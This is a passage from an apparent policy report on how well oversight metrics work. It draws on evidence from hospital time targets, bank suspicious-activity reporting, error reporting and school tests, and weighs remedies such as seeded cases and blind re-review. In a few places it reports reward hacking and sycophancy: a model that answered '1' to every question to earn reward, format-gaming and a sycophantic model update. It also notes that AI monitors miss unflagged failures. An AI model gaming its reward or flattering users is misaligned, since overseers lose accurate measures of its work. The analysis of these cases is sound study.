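Crashes are the hardest to hide because they often involve other people, but a company can still describe one misleadingly. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

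The rules also add a record that originates outside the company. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But after a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that the manufacturer fails to forward.

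## Evidence from hospitals, banks and schools

Companies were under pressure to score well in California's disengagement reports, but there is little independent evidence of the effects of that pressure. Hospitals, banks and schools have had numerical targets for longer, and researchers have sometimes compared the targeted numbers with deaths, prosecutions or results on a second test. These cases don't involve AI, but the targeted numbers resemble ones that AI systems log: time stamps, counts of escalations and reported errors, and test scores.

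### Time stamps: the four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over a poor record. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

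In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the first years of this regime, when the government also published rankings of hospitals. According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the second quarter of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share leaving within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points.

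Departures peaked at the four-hour mark, and Bevan and Hood describe several ways in which hospitals met the target:

- They brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance.
- They left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from other emergencies.
- To meet a related 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, they moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

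Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to fall below that limit. At one hospital's eye clinic, staff met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect for unmeasured work.

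Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye later answered part of that question in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), finding that the target saved lives.

They studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no systematic data from before the target, and no English hospital was exempt, so they used the peak in departures to estimate what would have happened without the deadline:

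1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes, where they assumed the deadline had no effect.
2. They used the curve to estimate departures between those times if there had been no deadline. The difference from the actual counts gave the number of patients whom hospitals had moved forward.
3. They made similar estimates for admissions and deaths. Patients who wait longer are more likely to need admission, so moving them forward changes the mix of patients leaving before four hours even if nobody's treatment changes. The team subtracted this effect.

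Among patients in the affected range, the deadline cut the average stay by 21 minutes. Those who would otherwise have stayed past the deadline left 59 minutes sooner. The deadline also raised the admission rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about an eighth. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or length of stay, so Gruber and his co-authors regard them largely as placeholders that let hospitals meet the deadline. The additional admissions raised inpatient costs by about 5%.

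Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, which is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 affected patients. The version that Gruber and colleagues published in 2023 has the same 14% and 21-minute figures.

Faster care seems to explain the benefit better than the additional admissions do. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, although admissions had not risen more for those diagnoses. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer additional admissions, but deaths fell by about as much. A later study of more than five million English patients supports this. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. That is a correlation, and patients who wait longest may differ in other ways.

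False time stamps don't appear to explain the result. Made-up times would probably have contained some final digits too often, and Gruber and colleagues estimated from this test that fewer than 1% of records were miscoded. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, even though a little falsification would have saved them a fine.

The method assumes that hospitals moved patients forward roughly at random. The patients they moved had slightly worse medical histories than the others, which would, if anything, make the estimate of lives saved too low. A larger limitation is that the study covers the deadline's effect on emergency patients but not the harm to people whose operations hospitals cancelled or who waited for an ambulance.

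This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that a gamed target must do harm. Hospitals admitted patients to end their measured wait, and patients still benefited because waiting is itself dangerous in an emergency. Whether the same would happen in a benefits office depends on which time it targets. A limit on how long claimants wait for a decision is fairly close to the hospital case, since delay harms a claimant without money. The comparison is poor for a minimum review time, such as the 60-second delay described earlier, because the wait itself does the claimant no good. A peak in the office's log just after 60 seconds would be good evidence that caseworkers were responding to the rule, but it would not show whether their decisions had become better or worse.

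### Escalation counts: banks that report too much

Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering to the authorities. In the United States the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and help investigators choose whom to pursue. A bank can be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report a launderer, but it faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

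The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what this imbalance does. In the model, a share α of transactions is laundering. The bank checks each transaction and receives a signal, suspicious or not, which is right with probability δ. It can then report the transaction or stay silent, but it can't tell the government how suspicious the transaction looked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unsuspicious transaction is really laundering is

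β = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Let I be the probability that investigators uncover laundering in an unreported transaction, F the fine for having missed it, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even an unsuspicious transaction if

β × I × F > c

Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then β is about 0.11%, or one in 892. If investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering and a report costs $50, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $446,000. For 10,000 transactions, the possible results are:

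| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering among them | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious transactions only | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Every transaction | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

In the second row, the bank has missed nothing, but a reported transaction is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random, so investigators are no better off than if the bank had reported nothing. In the model, prosecutions therefore increase at first as the fine rises, then fall back to where they started.

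Investigating harder can have the same effect as raising the fine. If investigators in the example found 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $223,000. Takáts concludes that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will then investigate harder anyway.

American data from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failures to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. But these data can't establish that fines caused the decline in prosecutions, because they are national totals and the attacks of September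 2001 changed financial enforcement in many ways at once.

The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing. American institutions filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a UK total of 866,616 for 2024–25. Banks filed about 85% of these, based on figures in the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report Annexes*.

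Some of these reports are clearly useful. In 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the American tax authority began with a filing under the bank reporting rules, usually a suspicious activity report. But FinCEN lists only about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4%, as naming people under investigation in five major FBI programmes. This figure doesn't measure how many reports were useful, since other agencies use them too and a report may matter years later. Still, the Treasury is dissatisfied, and in 2026 it proposed rules to direct banks' efforts towards higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, officials criticised existing programmes for too often measuring success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports.

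Pressure does not always lower the quality of reports, however. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which regulators inspected 325. They compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at similar uninspected banks. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%, mainly where the regulator followed up with a reprimand or a penalty. The share of reports that the Italian agency receiving them rated high-risk did not change significantly, which suggests that the banks were not just filing more needless reports.

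Regulators did not choose banks for inspection at random, and staff of the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections, wrote the study. The agency's ratings, which combine an algorithm with analysts' judgement, are only a proxy for real laundering. Still, the study is better evidence on the effect of pressure than the American totals because it has a comparison group.

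Each bank rates its reports for risk. After an inspection, the share it rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, while the agency's ratings did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have sincerely judged the transactions riskier, or may have wanted to look more diligent.

A second Italian study is less favourable. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the period from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that needless reports had probably increased while missed cases had fallen. They inferred the fall from a theoretical model because nobody can count missed cases directly. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since one estimates the effect of an inspection and the other follows a change in the whole system.

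Of the four cases, this one has the closest match in AI, because Takáts's inequality is not specific to banks. Suppose a benefits office charges its supplier £500 for each wrong recommendation that the model did not escalate to a senior officer, and each unnecessary escalation costs the supplier £1. The supplier does best if the model escalates every claim with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong, which might be nearly all of them. The log would show hardly any unescalated errors, but the senior officers would have little idea which of the escalated claims were likely to be wrong.

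Takáts's bank can only report or stay silent, whereas an AI model can attach a confidence score to each escalation. If the scores are honest, senior officers can start with the most doubtful claims, and excessive escalation does much less damage. But the Italian banks also assigned risk ratings, which rose under pressure without a matching change in the agency's ratings.

### Error reports: more harm or more candour

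Many hospitals ask staff to report mistakes and near misses. The number of reports depends on how many errors occur and what share of them staff report. A department that makes 100 errors and reports a fifth of them files 20 reports, while a safer department that makes 50 and reports four fifths files 40.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found a pattern of this kind in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who observed the units without knowing their error rates, found that staff in units with high rates were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight units is a very small sample, but a larger dataset from England is broadly consistent with these findings. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting* (2009), by Hutchinson, Young and colleagues,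 compared acute hospitals' reporting rates with independent measures of safety. Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have a better safety culture, but reporting rates had no apparent relationship with mortality.

A high count of reported failures is weak evidence of candour and almost no evidence of danger. Bevan and Hood give the example of St George's, a London hospital that twice drew attention to a run of poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. On a count of reported failures, it would have looked worse than a hospital that kept quiet.

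The AI counterpart is a log of the mistakes that caseworkers or users report in a system's outputs. The comparison is a good one because reporting an AI's mistake also takes time and can annoy a manager who chose the system. Rewarding a falling count would give staff a reason to stop reporting, and rewarding a rising count might bring in trivial complaints. The two hospital studies are evidence that the count is a poor proxy even before anyone is rewarded for it. Neither study tested such a reward, so its effect remains a prediction.

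### Test scores: gains on the test that counts

Schools offer a direct check on a targeted measure, because pupils can take a second test that has no consequences. In 1996 Chicago began to hold pupils back for low scores on a standardized test and to put schools with poor results on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), by the economist Brian Jacob, compared scores on that test with scores on a state test that had much lower stakes. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, faster than earlier trends in the city or results in comparable cities would suggest. But among younger pupils the policy did not raise scores on the state test.

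The gains on the first test may have been real. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had tried harder and had learned skills specific to that test. A pupil who has practised one style of question answers it better, but may know no more mathematics in general. Teachers also gave less attention to science and social studies, which had lower stakes, and placed more pupils in special education.

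Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms with both a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year and a suspicious pattern of answers. Such patterns included many pupils giving the same run of answers to consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

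Using two features matters because a jump in scores alone could also come from excellent teaching. In 2002 the school system let the researchers choose classrooms to retest under supervision. Scores fell substantially in the classrooms they suspected of cheating, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept almost all of their gains. This is unusually strong confirmation for a method of detecting gaming, although the method could find only cheating that left a pattern in the answers.

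A close parallel in AI is a supplier whose permission to sell a model depends on its accuracy on a fixed set of test claims. The model may get better at handling claims written in that style without getting better at deciding real ones, much as one of the language models described earlier gained six points by putting its answers in the required box. An office could check for this by testing the model on claims the supplier has never seen. Chicago's altered answers are closer to a falsified log. The lesson there is to combine signals, because an unusual score on its own is weak evidence of cheating.

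### From people to trained models

Bevan and Hood argue that how much people game a target depends on their motive and opportunity. Some staff share the aims of the people who set the target and would not manipulate the figures even if they could. They can keep a weak target useful for a while, although Bevan and Hood warn that honest staff may change their behaviour once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of cheating, even though many teachers presumably had the chance.

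A trained model can exploit a target without a motive of this kind if some output earns reward without serving the goal. The model that learned to answer "1" to every question did not have to want a high score or understand that it was cheating. So a target that works fairly well with conscientious staff could fail with a model, and the share of people who game a target is a poor guide to how often a model will exploit one.

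The good result from the emergency departments may also be harder to reproduce with an AI model. Doctors under the four-hour target still wanted their patients to live, and Gruber and colleagues point out that this probably limited how far hospitals would neglect one patient to get another out in time. A model rewarded for closing cases quickly would have no such restraint unless its developers also rewarded good outcomes or its earlier training had supplied one.

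## Proposed remedies and how well they work

Logs don't show what the correct decisions were, so the most useful remedies supply correct answers, either by planting cases whose answers the office already knows or by deciding past cases again. Other remedies try to reduce the pressure on the metric or to detect its failure sooner. Few of these remedies have a track record with AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

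Researchers have tested two remedies on models themselves: proper scoring rules for confidence and fixed rules for deferrals. The remedies in this table apply to reviewers and metrics.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | The log does not show how many errors reviewers miss | Long use at airports; a few experiments with AI outputs |
| Blind re-review of approvals | Nobody looks for errors in approved cases | Forensic laboratories use similar checks; only argued for with AI |
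| Trials of oversight as a compliance test | Good paperwork can hide poor oversight | Only argued for |
| Qualifying the AI and its reviewers together | The AI's accuracy is a poor guide to final decisions | Tried on 16 AI systems, with an assumed success rate for reviewers |
| Sets of metrics | People can game a single number | Only argued for with AI |
| Revalidation and expiry dates | A metric can fail unnoticed | Only argued for |
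| Separating diagnosis from reward | Rewards distort the metric | Tested in training AI models; only argued for with reviewers |
| Keeping some measures undisclosed | People prepare for the measure | Only argued for with AI |

### Seeded cases

To measure a catch rate, an office can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many its caseworkers override. It should also plant correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything will get a perfect score.

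Airports have tested screeners this way for years, using threat image projection. The system inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

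In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. Scores on seeded cases were therefore informative about performance, although screeners knew that the system was monitoring them.

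The scores also overstated performance, because screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones. Unrealistic images are a likely reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% of the images visibly flawed or implausible, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. A screener who learns to spot odd-looking images can score well without getting better at finding real threats. A caseworker could likewise learn to recognize seeded claims by their unusually tidy files.

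Careful preparation can make test cases hard to recognise. Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that it had begun adding mock samples to ordinary laboratory work so that analysts would not know when it was testing them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* explains that declared tests are a limited check on the whole system because analysts know about them. The laboratory submitted 317 blind blood-alcohol cases in under three years. Across its departments, analysts completed 901 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and identified only 51 as tests, though they may have suspected others without reporting it.

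The scoring needs care too. The laboratory's firearms examiners gave no wrong answers in 570 blind determinations, but they called about 40% of comparisons inconclusive when a definite answer existed. A benefits office should decide in advance how to score a caseworker who escalates a seeded claim. If escalation never counts as a miss, caseworkers can protect their scores by escalating anything that looks odd.

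Small samples are another problem. Suppose the office plants 40 wrong recommendations and its caseworkers catch 20. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.155

so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 385 seeded cases.

Judging individuals is harder still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. This is the same fraction as the real share of a gain in the regressional model. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 projected images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. For scores that have consequences for people, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. In the last half-year, that required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

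If 3% of claims were seeded, a caseworker who reviews 1,000 claims in half a year would see only 30 seeded ones. If caseworkers differed as much as the screeners did, the reliability of their scores would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4. An office could use such scores to assess a whole team, but it would be unfair to discipline anyone over them.

Reliability fell at the airport because average scores rose to around 90%, leaving little room for screeners to differ. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners may have become better at the job or come to recognise the images, but it was not possible to tell which from the data.

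Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. The paper also reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes unlabelled images with test images and gives feedback on the test images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Raising their share of the test images from 20% to 50% reduced the number of cancerous cells that people missed.

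Seeding can improve review as well as measure it, but the measured catch rate may hold only while the seeding continues. People who expect more errors also raise more false alarms. Suppose seeding doubles a team's catch rate from 30% to 60% and raises its false override rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the team would catch 30 more errors and make 9 more false overrides. If the AI is wrong in only 10, the team would catch 3 more errors and make about 10 more false overrides, so the team's decisions would get worse.

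AI reviewers also respond to the expected error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that checked figures extracted from company accounts. It could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. The model checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the seeded errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, and the results are not direct evidence about people. But an office that tests an AI reviewer should avoid telling it to expect an unusually high error rate, because it may then check more than it normally would.

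The ICO suggests mystery shopping, which would add something like seeded cases to the review of AI decisions. Its guidance describes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI." The wording is awkward, and the guidance does not specify how many cases to use or what result would be acceptable.

A planted error must also never reach a real claimant. The office can invent the claimant, or it can alter the recommendation on a real claim and have the software block the decision if the caseworker misses the error. Using a real claim makes the file more realistic, but it delays a real person's case and depends on the block working every time.

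### Blind re-review of approvals

An office that reviews only its overrides learns how many were correct, but misses the errors that caseworkers approved. To find those, it can have a second officer decide a random sample of approved cases from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision.

If a share q of approvals is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when q is about 3/n. An office that re-reviews a random sample of 300 approvals and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are wrong. If it finds three errors, its best estimate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%.

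Re-reviewing both approvals and overrides provides numbers that are missing from the log. Team B, for example, overrode 50 of 1,000 recommendations. If the office re-reviews all 50 overrides, it will find that only 5 were correct. A random sample of 300 of the 950 approvals should contain about 30 errors, which implies about 95 in all. The AI was therefore wrong in about 100 cases, and the team caught about 5% of those mistakes while overriding 45 of about 900 right answers. Samples of the same size would contain about 16 errors for team A and 2 for team C, so the office could distinguish the three teams even though their override rates are identical.

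At two hours a case, 350 re-reviews would take 700 hours, or about 19 weeks of one officer's time. Sampling 300 approvals from each of 20 caseworkers would take 12,000 hours. Most offices probably have enough staff time to check a team as a whole once or twice a year, but not to rank its members.

Random sampling is impractical for measuring rare failures. To show that fewer than one approval in 10,000 is dangerous, an organisation would need to re-review about 30,000 approvals and find no dangerous ones. Seeded cases are more useful because the organisation can plant as many dangerous cases as it needs.

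Large AI developers already have too much output for people to check closely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. People who read only flagged records cannot discover what the monitors failed to flag. Reading a random sample of unflagged records as well would expose common failures, but would probably miss the rare ones that matter most.

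Experts also make mistakes when they re-review. Suppose 1% of approvals are wrong, and the second officer reaches the wrong answer in 3% of cases. In a sample of 300, the officer would disagree with about 12 approvals, of which only 3 would be real errors. The office could send those 12 to another officer, again without showing the earlier decisions. This would remove most of the false alarms but would not recover errors that the second officer missed. If second officers notice only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

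Some disagreements cannot be resolved quickly, like the one between the two groups of experts who judged overrides of drug warnings. Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students seemed to miss slightly more of the cancerous cells than a single student did. The typical student already missed more than half of them, so voting reinforced the shared mistake.

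Houston Forensic Science Center also introduced a form of blind re-review in its firearms section, where a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing what the first one found. The announcement contains no results. For AI, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check that requires less work because nobody has to decide each case again. Companies would randomly sample AI-generated research outputs, record what kind of human review each received, and track defects found later, including their severity and how long they took to find. However, this method would count work with undetected defects as good.

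### Testing oversight directly

An auditor could check whether an office complies with Article 14 of the AI Act by inspecting its paperwork or testing its reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options between these two.

A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Completing it takes little time or money, but an office could meet every item even if its staff approve whatever they see. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study could reject the dangerous command, but most approved it.

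In an empirical trial, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions. This measures much of what the law is trying to achieve. Langer and colleagues also raise several objections:

- Trials need people who can design and interpret experiments, which small businesses may not be able to afford.
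- A result from one setting may not apply to another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the trial after a software update or a change of staff.
- Some requirements have no clear right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be met at once.

Langer and colleagues ran no trial themselves, but they suggest that auditors could start with a checklist and run a trial if the result is unclear. This would save money, but an office with good paperwork and poor reviewers would get a clear pass and never face a trial. Auditors could reduce that risk by also running trials at a few randomly chosen offices.

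*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a remedy between a checklist and a full experiment, pairing each condition for good oversight with an indicator. The indicator for competence is how many seeded faults reviewers catch without the machine's help. For independent judgement, it is the share of decisions in which reviewers recorded their own view before seeing the machine's. The indicators have not been tested as a set, and logging an earlier view does not prove that the reviewer thought about the decision.

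Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from the final decisions instead. Their method, READY, accepts an AI's output automatically if its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × aₕ

where c is the share of cases accepted automatically, a is the share of those that are right, and aₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right decision.

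The model described earlier passed 75% of claims automatically with 95% accuracy, and was right on only 35% of the others. If caseworkers approve everything they receive, aₕ is 0.35 and overall reliability is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80%. If they catch half of the AI's mistakes and falsely override 10% of its right answers, they would get 64% of their cases right, raising overall reliability to about 87%. Overall reliability would reach 92% only if they got 83% of their cases right. READY reports this break-even figure, which gives an auditor a specific number to test.

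READY also guards against choosing a threshold that met the target by chance. Developers choose the cheapest threshold that meets the target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on cases they have not used. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of the margin of error is above the target. If it fails, developers can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems that answered questions about patient records, using 750 cases. Ranking the systems by accuracy would have hidden a difference in how much human review they needed. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%, but at a target of 76%, people needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

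However, the study assumed a success rate for human review instead of measuring it. The comparison is therefore evidence of how well each model's confidence sorted its answers, not of whether real doctors would correct them. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers receive unusually hard cases, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases could be too high. The office could measure the rate with seeded cases or blind re-review if it drew the cases from the claims that the AI sends to people.

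### Measures that constrain one another

If one metric is easy to game, an office could use several that are hard to game at the same time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) calls this metrics pluralism. Its example is a hiring system with separate measures for whether it identifies suitable candidates, selects different groups at equal rates, and performs consistently on different sets of applicants. The essay opposes merging these measures into one score, because an improvement in one could then hide a decline in another.

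In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, sorted the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The essay presents them as metrics pluralism in action, which seems to give them too much credit. NIST says that it drew the categories from three workshops and a literature review, and that the report's main purpose was to document gaps and open questions. An office can use the categories to check what it has forgotten to monitor, but it would still have to find measures that work for each one.

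The main objection is that people can game all the measures in a published set at once. Suppose an office requires an override rate between 3% and 8%, an average review time above two minutes and a typed reason for every override. A caseworker could override 5% of cases at random, leave each file open while answering email and paste in the same few reasons. All three measures would look healthy because none of them depends on whether the decisions are correct. Adding a false override rate from seeded cases would help, since random overrides would raise that rate. California's replacement for disengagement reports is also a set of measures, and a company could exploit the definitions of several of them.

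Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could cheat a metric before adopting it. A director could ask a few caseworkers how they would meet all the requirements without reading a file. This takes little effort and would have exposed the flaws in the set above in an afternoon, but it cannot find tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

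The business experiments on surrogation give some support for using several measures, but they studied people who mistake a measure for the goal it represents. They do not show that using several measures makes deliberate gaming harder. The multitask model predicts that adding a measure will protect the task it covers but still leave people a reason to neglect whatever is unmeasured.

### Revalidation and expiry dates

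A metric that once tracked decision quality may stop doing so, and the log will not show the change. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes that every major evaluation framework should expire unless somebody shows that it still works. It lists warning signs, including sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best performers, and test gains that do not appear in real outcomes. The airport data showed mild versions of the first two signs, but nobody could tell whether the screeners had improved or only their scores had.

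An office can test a confidence score by re-reviewing cases on both sides of its threshold. Suppose it blindly re-reviews 150 recommendations with confidence above 0.90 and 150 below, both when it introduces the model and a year later:

| | Right, confidence above 0.90 | Right, confidence below 0.90 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| One year later | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

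Each difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. The score clearly separated good recommendations from bad ones at the start, but a year later it may no longer do so. The fall from 15 points to 2 is also unlikely to be due to chance. The office should stop using the score to approve claims automatically until it knows why the difference fell.

Testing an override rate is harder because it describes a caseworker or a team, not a single case. The office would re-review a sample of each caseworker's cases and calculate the correlation between override rates and the quality of final decisions. With 20 caseworkers, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 with reasonable certainty would take about 110 caseworkers in each period. Measurement error also weakens the observed correlation. If the re-reviewed quality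 scores had a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect metric would show a correlation of only about 0.63.

An office should run such a test both before and after it attaches a reward to the metric. If it introduces the reward in a randomly chosen half of its teams, it can also separate the effect of the reward from the effects of a new model or a change in claims.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the metric. Without an expiry date, a director has little reason to pay for a test that might discredit a flattering number. However, frequent changes make it hard to compare one year with another, and a replacement metric may be worse.

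Regular testing of metrics is sensible because an office rarely knows in advance which ones will last. The essay goes too far when it justifies expiry dates by arguing that all metrics decay under enough pressure. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, selecting on a metric can keep improving the goal. Replacing only part of a measure may also be enough. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest projected images when average scores approach 90%.

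### Keeping diagnosis apart from reward

An office can use one measure to find problems and another to decide pay or permission. Caseworkers then have less reason to distort the diagnostic measure. For example, results on seeded cases could go to a trainer, who helps individuals, while the director sees only the team's total.

Experiments on models support keeping an unrewarded check. Shafayat and colleagues knew when to stop training because they had kept some problems with known answers out of the reward. OpenAI's sycophantic update illustrates the risk of using the same kind of measure to reward a model and to check it. Chicago's state test also served as an unrewarded check, although the city had not designed it as one.

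With human reviewers, the separation may not last. A director who sees poor results will be tempted to act on them, and staff who expect this will behave as though the measure were already a target. Surrogation can also occur without any reward. And if poor results never have consequences, a careless reviewer may have no reason to improve.

The airport evidence suggests that complete separation is not always necessary. Screeners with low scores faced extra training under EU rules, yet scores still predicted how screeners did in covert tests. A measure may therefore remain useful even when it carries a modest consequence, particularly if the office controls the test cases rather than the people it measures. But the study covered only one airport and did not compare screeners with and without consequences.

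### How much to disclose

Keeping a measure secret is a simple way to stop people from preparing for it. Manheim also considers choosing at random what to measure, using diverse measures, and deciding on the measure after the work is done. A director could announce that bonuses will depend on decision quality and wait until December to choose which cases to check and how to check them. Caseworkers would then have to do everything reasonably well.

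The people and companies being measured might also consider secret measures unfair, with some justification. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and people's sense of fairness, and that the law may require transparency. A caseworker who loses a bonus, or a supplier that loses permission to sell its model, needs to know the rule to contest the decision. Secrecy also lets managers choose measures that benefit their favourites. Claimants are affected too, because they cannot judge whether an office's oversight is adequate if its methods are secret.

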